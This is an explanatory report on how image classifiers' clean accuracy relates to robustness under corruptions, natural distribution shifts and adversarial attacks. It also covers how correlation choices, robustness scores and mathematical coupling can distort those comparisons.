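# Clean Accuracy and Robustness Across Many Trained Image Classifiers

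## What do studies of accuracy and robustness measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images from the same source as the training images that it labels correctly. Robustness is how well the classifier performs when the images change, whether because the camera shook, the photographs come from a different source, or someone altered the pixels on purpose to cause a mistake.

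Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through a test set that everybody already has. Robustness takes more work to measure, since somebody has to alter images or collect new ones, and a thorough attack on a single image can take thousands of runs of the model. If the more accurate of two classifiers were nearly always the more robust one too, most users could skip the robustness tests. Researchers have tried to find out whether this is so by testing collections of 18 to more than 6,000 classifiers and checking whether clean accuracy and robustness rise and fall together.

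Most of these studies use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021, *Robust ART*). Accuracy on ImageNet usually means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. By this measure, AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, gets 56.5%, and the best model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gets 82.9%.

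### Corrupted images and natural shifts

The simplest way to test robustness is to damage the test images and count how many the model still classifies correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this for ImageNet with 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions of each test image. The original labels still apply because the damage doesn't change what the image shows. A smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, does the same for CIFAR-10. Researchers are not supposed to train models on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test how models handle damage they have not seen.

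The plainest score is corruption accuracy, the share of damaged images that the model labels correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred an error score that allows for some corruptions being harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does). For each corruption type they add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet)

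The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, scores 76.7, which means that its error is, on average over the corruption types, about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it mislabels 76.7% of the damaged images. A network can score above 100 even if its clean error is lower than AlexNet's. The small network SqueezeNet has a clean error of 41.8%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, but an mCE of 104.4. Because a lower mCE is better, a plot of clean accuracy against mCE slopes downward when more accurate models are also more robust. A strong negative correlation therefore supports using clean accuracy as a stand-in for robustness. A related score, relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures only how much worse the network does on damaged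 images than on clean ones.

A natural shift is a test set of unedited images collected differently from the training images, sometimes only very slightly. Real photographs vary in ways that noise filters don't imitate. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, from a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels in the same way. Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models.

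Other test sets depart further from the original:

- **ObjectNet** contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's, as *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes it. Crowd workers photographed household objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms. Leading models do about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-R**, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.
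- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white images from web searches for "sketch of" each class name, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet labels 12% of them correctly.

ResNet-50's error is 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 23.9% over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so those 200 classes are much easier than the average class. A fair comparison has to use the same classes for both sets of images. Comparing accuracy on the renditions with ordinary accuracy on all of ImageNet would understate the drop by 16 points.

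A test set can also be biased against particular models. ImageNet-A consists of real, unedited photographs that its makers selected because ResNet models get them wrong. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that ImageNet-A therefore lacks the neutrality between models that a test set should have if the aim is to rank them.

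### Adversarial attacks

Corruptions, such as random noise, are chosen without using the model. An adversarial attack uses the model, or at least its answers, to look for the small change that does the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore describe corruption tests as measuring average-case performance and adversarial tests as measuring worst-case performance. A model may classify images correctly under random noise and still fail on an equally faint pattern computed for that model.

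The perturbation budget, usually written ε, defines how small a change must be. In the most common version, the ℓ∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than ε, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, which allows a large change to a few pixels. Typical ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, about 3% and 1.6% of the brightness range. An adversarial score means little without its budget. Tang and colleagues, for example, used 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 on the same ImageNet models, a sixteenfold range.

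The oldest of the attacks that matter here is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means lowering its loss L, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label y. FGSM works the other way. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

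x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one gradient calculation is enough to find a change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. A change of at most ε = 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, altered the label that GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet picture. With ε = 0.1, the same method raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to 87%.

But FGSM is a crude attack. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) observes, its inventors designed it for speed and did not mean it to find the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step it recomputes the gradient and pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge:

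x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_now, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points inside the budget and found that it kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would struggle to do much better. Repeated steps make the attack much stronger than FGSM's single step. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tried to make 18 ImageNet models assign a chosen wrong label to each image. FGSM succeeded on fewer than 3% of images in every setting, while ten steps of an iterative version reached high success rates on all 18 models.

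PGD can also fail without any obvious sign. If a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. The model then looks robust, although a small change may still fool it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to address this. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that avoids the vanishing gradient. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. The model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

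A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. One CIFAR-10 defence retested with AutoAttack had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its accuracy was 89.48% against the first PGD variant alone, 35.82% against Square Attack, and 0.00% against the full set of attacks. Its developers had reported an adversarial accuracy of 31.4%. Across 49 models, accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 points below for 13. Any measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it, and a weak attack may rank models by how well they interfere with that attack.

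Researchers report the outcome of an attack in several ways that are easy to mix up. Adversarial accuracy is the share of *all* test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate looks only at images the model got right to begin with, and is the share of those that the attack turns into mistakes. A line of arithmetic links them:

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

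Suppose one model has a clean accuracy of 80% and the attack succeeds on half of the images it classifies correctly, so its adversarial accuracy is 40%. A second model has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 40%, so its adversarial accuracy is 36%. The first model does better on adversarial accuracy and the second does better on attack success rate, and both results are correct. The terminology adds to the confusion. Tang and colleagues define adversarial robustness as 1 minus the attack success rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which gives the same number for any single attack.

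The remaining option is to measure robustness without a fixed budget. For each model, Su and colleagues searched for the smallest distortion of each image that would fool the model, then averaged the sizes. A larger average means a more robust model. This measure is useful when success rates under a fixed budget are too similar to compare models. The attacks they used for it succeeded on nearly 100% of images for all 18 models, but the average distortion still showed which models were more robust.

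### From scores to a correlation

The studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers gather a set of trained models, called a model pool, and score every model on every test. Ideally, they use the same images and prepare them the same way, because even details like resolution can shift the results. Djolonga and colleagues found that changing the test resolution removed part of the robustness problem for some models. The researchers then plot one point per model, with clean accuracy on one axis and the robustness score on the other. Often they fit a line through the points, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNetV2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also scores models by effective robustness, their height above such a line. Finally, many studies summarize the plot with a single correlation coefficient between −1 and 1.

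Three coefficients are in common use, and they answer different questions. Take five invented models:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a natural shift (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 44 | 20 |
| B | 76 | 64 | 45 |
| C | 77 | 66 | 44 |
| D | 78 | 65 | 43 |
| E | 79 | 68 | 42 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each model, take the distance of both scores from their averages and multiply the two; add up the products over all models; then divide by a measure of the overall spread:

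r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For clean accuracy against the natural shift this gives 0.996.

Spearman's rho compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. With no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Under the natural shift only C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.9. Kendall's tau compares models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs, and the model with the higher clean accuracy does better under the shift in nine of them and worse in one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. All three coefficients describe the same relationship here, but their values differ, so a tau from one study should not be compared directly with an r from another.

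In the corruption column, Pearson's r is 0.98, but Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2. Pearson's r is high because model A is so far below the rest on both scores that a line from A to the cluster of other models passes close to every point. Within the cluster, the ranking by corruption score is the exact reverse of the ranking by clean accuracy. Without A, all three coefficients are −1. Real pools have similar outliers. For example, AlexNet, at 56.5%, is often plotted with networks between 70% and 83%.

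The 0.98 is misleading for someone choosing among B, C, D and E. But rank coefficients give a swap between two models half a point apart the same weight as a swap between models 20 points apart, and half a point may be noise. Recht and colleagues put the 95% margin of error on a test set of 10,000 images at up to ±1 percentage point. On 1,000 images, a common number for attacks that need heavy computation, it is about ±3 points.

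### Where the models come from

Many pools consist of models that other people have trained and published. Hesse and colleagues downloaded 326 public ImageNet models and reported Spearman correlations among nine measures of quality. Such a pool is large and realistic, but its models differ in architecture, training data, training recipe and age all at once.

Leaderboards cover a narrower range of models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that ranks more than 120 models, mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and offers over 80 for download. People submit models for their resistance to attacks, which typically comes from adversarial training. This training tends to lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that the leaderboard lacks ordinary models for comparison. A correlation across the leaderboard therefore covers only models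 built to be robust.

Other studies use networks from architecture searches. NAS-Bench-201 is a catalogue of small networks that share one outer skeleton and differ in the operations inside a repeated block. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports tests of all 6,466 distinct designs in it on corrupted images and under attack. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, one of AutoAttack's PGD variants and Square Attack, according to *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023). Little besides the design varies in these tests, but every network is small and the images are low-resolution. Tang and colleagues trained their own pool for ImageNet, consisting of 49 well-known architectures under matched training settings, and added some 1,200 networks from architecture searches.

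A correlation coefficient describes only the pool of models it was computed from. Djolonga and colleagues warn that their results depend on the size and make-up of their set of 39 models and might differ for another set. A correlation also does not show what will happen to one model when its developer changes it. In the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-152 raised accuracy on the renditions from 36.1% to 41.3% and clean accuracy on the same 200 classes from 92.1% to 93.2%. Keeping ResNet-50 but adding training images repainted in the style of artworks raised rendition accuracy about as much, to 41.5%, but lowered clean accuracy to 91.1%. The correlation would therefore be positive in a pool that varied mainly in network size, but might well be negative in one that varied mainly in training techniques like this one.

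## How does the choice of robustness score change the correlation?

Suppose researchers test two models on clean images and on a natural shift. Model A gets 80% of the clean images right and 75% of the shifted ones. Model B gets 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both test sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points under the shift, while A's drops by only 5. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses this invented pair to argue that A is the more robust model, even though anyone who wanted the fewest mistakes on the shifted images would pick B.

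| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the shift | 75% | 76% | B |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Robustness ratio | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| Effective robustness (if the shift were ImageNetV2) | +6.2 points | −6.3 points | A |

In a pool of pairs like this one, clean accuracy would correlate positively with accuracy under the shift and negatively with robustness as measured by each of the other three scores.

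### Effective robustness and relative robustness

The last row of the table compares each model with what is normal for its clean accuracy. The definition is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the clean accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy x would have. To find β, researchers take models trained without any special robustness technique and rewrite both accuracies on the logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)). They then fit a straight line through the points by linear regression and convert the result back into an accuracy:

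logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

A straight line fitted to the raw percentages could predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. The logit scale prevents this and also gives a better fit. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared three scales for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. The line explained 98.4% of the variance on the raw scale, 99.5% on the probit scale (a similar stretching based on the normal distribution) and 99.6% on the logit scale. These differences are small, but models with an effective robustness above one point are very rare, so an error of one point in β can matter.

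The fitted line for ImageNetV2 has slope w = 0.9225 and intercept b = −0.4896 on the logit scale. Model A's clean accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386, which the line maps to 0.789, or 68.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2. A's actual accuracy there is 75%, 6.2 points higher than predicted. The line predicts 82.3% for model B, whose actual accuracy is 6.3 points lower.

An effective robustness value depends on how well the line used to calculate it fits. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that the fit can be poor, and therefore judges whether a gain is significant by the standard deviation of the points used to fit the line. The value also depends on the choice of clean test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure "single-ID" effective robustness because it relies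 on one clean test set, and fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC-15M, another image collection.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model good. A training method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. For this reason *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* adds a second score, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained with some method to the same model f without it:

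τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The two scores can move in opposite directions. The following invented example starts with a model that lies exactly on the ImageNetV2 line.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Prediction of the line (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 0 | – |
| With method 1 | 66 | 58.0 | 53.1 | +4.9 | −6.0 |
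| With method 2 | 86 | 74.0 | 76.6 | −2.6 | +10.0 |

Method 1 lowers clean accuracy by ten points, so the accuracy the line predicts on the shifted images falls by 10.9 points. The model scores 4.9 points above this lower prediction but 6.0 points below its original accuracy on the shifted images. Method 2 raises accuracy on both test sets, but by less on the shifted images than the line predicts. For a starting model on the line, relative robustness equals effective robustness plus the change in the line's prediction. For method 1, that is 4.9 − 10.9 = −6.0.

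Both cases occur in practice. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness on a test that counts the hardest of several neighbouring video frames. The second case occurs during fine-tuning, when developers take a model trained on one large dataset and train it further on another. Andreassen and colleagues found that such models rise above the line partway through and then sink back towards it, while their clean and shifted accuracies both keep improving. Stopping training at the peak of effective robustness would therefore produce a classifier that is less accurate on both test sets than one trained for longer.

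*Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses "relative robustness" in a second sense, to mean what this report calls the robustness ratio. It describes the ratio as independent of absolute performance, but also reports a linear relationship between the ratio and accuracy. Such a relationship can arise even if no model is unusually robust.

### Models that all lie on one line

Imagine a shift under which every model obeys the same rule exactly:

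logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(clean accuracy) − 1

The shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by 0.37, so no model is more or less robust than expected from the trend.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Robustness ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 60 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 90 | 76.8 | 13.2 | 0.85 | 0 |

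Measured by the robustness ratio, more accurate models in this pool are always more robust. Rearranging the rule gives ratio = 0.37 / (1 − 0.63 × clean accuracy), which rises from 0.37 at zero clean accuracy to 1 at perfect clean accuracy.

The drop, by contrast, grows until clean accuracy reaches about 62%, where it peaks at 24.5 points, and then shrinks. For the same shift, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the drop would therefore be +1 among models with clean accuracy between 30% and 60%, where more accurate models lose more, and −1 among models between 65% and 90%, where they lose less.

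AlexNet and ResNet-50 come close to this pattern on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50's error for each corruption as a multiple of AlexNet's, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's own errors, so multiplying the two recovers ResNet-50's plain error rates. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to 21.1%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 39.0%. ResNet-50 has the higher corruption accuracy and the higher ratio (0.51 against 0.37), but also the larger drop (37.1 points against 35.4). By the ratio alone, ResNet-50 would look like a large advance in robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead concluded from their relative mCE, which is built on such drops, that robustness relative to clean performance had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The logit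 scale also shows little change, with both networks falling by about 1.6.

### Correlations that arise from the arithmetic

A drop contains the clean accuracy that researchers then correlate it with. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, and it can produce a strong correlation from unrelated numbers. Let X be clean accuracy and Y accuracy under the shift, and suppose that they are independent and have the same variance σ². The covariance of the change Y − X with X is

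Cov(Y − X, X) = Cov(Y, X) − Var(X) = 0 − σ² = −σ²

The variance of Y − X is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 · σ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(Y − X, X) = −σ² / (√2 · σ · σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

So if someone shuffled the shifted accuracies at random among the models, the more accurate models would still appear to lose more.

Real clean and shifted accuracies are seldom independent. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, met the same problem in medicine, where researchers had correlated patients' first test scores with their later improvement. They give the general formula, in which r is the correlation between X and Y:

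corr(Y − X, X) = (r·σ_Y − σ_X) / √(σ_Y² + σ_X² − 2r·σ_X·σ_Y)

In a pool where clean and shifted accuracy are strongly correlated (r = 0.9), the correlation between clean accuracy and the change is −0.93 if the shifted accuracies are half as spread out as the clean ones, −0.22 if the spreads are equal, and +0.47 if the shifted accuracies are one and a half times as spread out. Clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy equally well in all three cases. The sign of the correlation with the change depends on how much the shift narrows or widens the spread of accuracies, which is also why the drop changed direction at 62% in the example above.

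Dividing has the same problem as subtracting. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that the correlation between X and Y/X is also about −0.71 when X and Y are independent and have the same mean and spread, so zero is the wrong value to test against. In one of its examples, with 47 gum lesions, the correlation between the initial depth of the pocket and the percentage reduction after surgery was 0.35. The arithmetic alone would have produced 0.63, so deeper pockets improved proportionally less, even though the positive correlation seems to show the opposite.

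Dividing several kinds of robustness score by the same quantity can also create artificial correlations among them. Tu cites Karl Pearson's 1897 finding that if three quantities are unrelated and vary equally in proportion to their means, dividing two of them by the third gives ratios that correlate at about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues divide adversarial, corruption and out-of-domain accuracy by the same clean accuracy to make the scores depend less on it. The artificial correlation among such scores is probably small if clean accuracy varies little between models compared with the other accuracies, but it could be large in a pool that ranges from very weak to very strong classifiers.

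*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* describes one remedy, applied to stroke data, which is to correlate the difference X − Y with the sum X + Y. This correlation is zero whenever X and Y have equal variances, however strongly they are related. Hope and colleagues recommend that any correlation involving the change be published with the correlation between X and Y and the ratio of their spreads. Reporting these for classifiers would add one line to a results table.

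Effective robustness avoids the coupling, but it has almost no linear correlation with clean accuracy among the models used to fit β, because a regression line leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictor. A finding that clean accuracy "does not predict" effective robustness in that group therefore follows from the fitting method. The comparison is more informative for models left out of the fit, such as those trained on far more data.

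### Attack scores, floors and ceilings

Under attack, a model's adversarial accuracy is its clean accuracy times (1 minus the attack success rate). Two models with clean accuracies of 60% and 85% that both lose 90% of their correct answers therefore have adversarial accuracies of 6% and 8.5%. If every model in a large pool had this same attack success rate, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy would correlate perfectly. *RDI* (2025) instead defines "adversarial accuracy" as 1 minus the attack success rate, which would be 10% for both models.

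In this example both models are close to a floor, the lowest score a test can give. When an attack is so strong that nearly every model scores close to 0%, as happens to many normally trained models under AutoAttack, adversarial accuracy no longer distinguishes the models. The drop becomes misleading, because if every adversarial accuracy is 0%, each model's drop equals its clean accuracy and the most accurate model looks the least robust. A smaller perturbation budget can make the differences measurable again.

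Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, and 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which has 200. ImageNet-A is made up of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 all score near 0.5% on it, while for more accurate models, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line fits this pattern badly, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* fits two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

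A ceiling on scores distorts the correlation in a similar way. Hope and colleagues simulated patients with first scores spread evenly from 0 to 65 on a 66-point scale, gave every patient 33 points of improvement, and capped the results at 66. Patients who started above 33 could not gain the full 33 points, so the correlation between first score and improvement was −0.90. It was still −0.88 after they shuffled the final scores among the patients. Classifiers run into a ceiling when the clean test is too easy. On some video benchmarks, most models get between 93% and 99% of the matching ImageNet images right, a range of only six points. The logit scale helps by making the step from 93% to 99% as long as the step from 50% to 88%.

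However, the logit scale also magnifies noise when adversarial accuracy is close to zero. If a model correctly classifies ten of 1,000 attacked images, its adversarial accuracy is 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. On the logit scale, the uncertainty at 1% is about five times as large as at 50%. If the model classifies none of the attacked images correctly, its logit is undefined.

Sampling error also weakens correlations. Suppose the true adversarial accuracies in a pool centre on 7% and have a standard deviation of one point. Testing on 1,000 images adds random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If those errors were independent, a perfect correlation with clean accuracy would appear as roughly 0.78. The effect is smaller when every model is tested on the same images, since an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together. The attack success rate is also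 noisier for less accurate models, because it is measured only on images the model classifies correctly before the attack. A sample of 1,000 images provides about 600 of these for a model with 60% clean accuracy and about 850 for a model with 85%.

### Averages over many corruptions

mCE gives some corruptions more weight than others because it divides each corruption error by AlexNet's, which ranges from 56% under changed brightness to 92% under impulse noise (random coloured specks). Reducing the brightness error by one point therefore lowers mCE about 1.6 times as much as reducing the impulse-noise error by one point. Suppose one method cuts the brightness error by five points, another cuts the impulse-noise error by seven, and neither changes anything else. The second method has the better average accuracy, but the first has the better mCE. The choice of baseline can thus change which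 of two close models comes first. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, even one with 100% error everywhere, which would turn mCE into a plain average. That is true if the aim is only to put corruptions on a common scale.

The selection of corruptions has a larger effect. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) trained one network on images with one corruption and a second on images with another, then tested how robust each became to the corruption it had not seen. Noises, blurs and other corruptions that damage texture overlapped heavily. ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types include three noises, four blurs and pixelation, so more than half of its average comes from closely related tests.

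They then scored an ordinary ResNet-50 and four models known for doing well on ImageNet-C. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a random square. Neither overlaps with any corruption in ImageNet-C.

| Model | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other ImageNet-C types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
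| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT beats AugMix by six points on the first group but loses to it by three on the second. DeepAugment is the best of the five models on both ImageNet-C groups and the worst on both new corruptions. Five models are too few for a general rule, but the reversal is large, and these methods would have ranked very differently on a benchmark with more border-type corruptions.

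Averaging over severity also hides changes in how classifiers rank. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and a painted style, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Under the painted style, a standard vision transformer held up better than the other architectures when the change was mild but worse when it was strong. The paper recommends reporting accuracy at several strengths instead of one average.

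*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) models such crossings simply, by assuming that accuracy falls linearly with noise. A classifier that starts four points behind another but loses eight points per noise level instead of ten catches up at noise level two. The paper scores robustness by the change in a classifier's rank between clean and noisy images. This score also has a ceiling, because the classifier with the highest clean accuracy can't move up in rank.

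### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Which model will make the fewest mistakes on altered or shifted images? | Accuracy on those images |
| How much worse will a given model do than its clean accuracy suggests? | Accuracy drop |
| How often does an attack overturn a correct answer? | Attack success rate |
| What fraction of its clean accuracy does a model keep? | Robustness ratio |
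| Does a model do better than others with the same clean accuracy? | Effective robustness |
| Did a new training method help on shifted images? | Relative robustness |

Someone choosing a model for use on shifted images needs the first row. If clean accuracy ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as accuracy under the shift, they can use it to choose, however it correlates with the drop or the ratio. Effective robustness helps them decide whether a separate robustness test is worth running. If every candidate lies within a point of a well-fitted trend line, the test will add little to what clean accuracy already shows. If some lie five or ten points away, the test could change which model they choose.

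## Does clean accuracy predict accuracy on corrupted and naturally shifted images?

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, keeping the changes that raised the score. Some of the progress might therefore have come from fitting those particular images, which is called adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues built their new test sets to test this. If overfitting explained the progress, the newest models, which had been through the most rounds of tuning, should do little or no better than older models on new images.

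Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, a wider range than on ImageNetV2. But the ranking hardly moved. ResNet-152 was 21st on both ImageNet test sets and AlexNet was 64th on both. NASNet rose from fourth place to first, but only 0.4 points of clean accuracy had separated it from the leader. Straight lines summarized the results well (all figures in percent):

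ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × clean accuracy − 20.2

new CIFAR-10 accuracy = 1.69 × clean accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new test, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out a milder form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new test by the same amount.

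"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested whether the drop came from small differences in how people had checked the labels. It compared three versions of the new ImageNet test set, drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs, that differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a picture showed its class. In the main version, 73% of workers on average had selected each picture, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. In a version with 85% agreement it fell by 3.2 points, and in one with 93% agreement it rose by 2.1. All the labels were correct, but accuracy still varied by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy. On all three versions, the models lay close to a straight line when new accuracy was plotted against clean accuracy. Clean accuracy thus predicted which model would do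 better on each version, but predicting how well a model will do requires measuring the line for that particular shift.

### The 204-model testbed

A year later, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. It divides the models into 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness technique (such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture) and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. These add up to 194, ten fewer than the stated total. The trend lines' r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that clean accuracy accounts for, was high on four natural shifts:

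| Test set | What changes | Classes | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by the same procedure | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in odd poses and places | 113 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 30 | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single video frames | 24 | 0.83 |

The fit is weaker on YTBB-Robust, probably because its categories don't match ImageNet's well. The video test sets are also small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so each model's score is noisier.

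Most robustness techniques did not lift models above these lines. The main exceptions among accurate models were some of those trained on more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used Google's internal collection of 300 million images, scored 1.1 points above it, losing 7.5 points under the shift instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line, so the number of images can't fully explain the differences.

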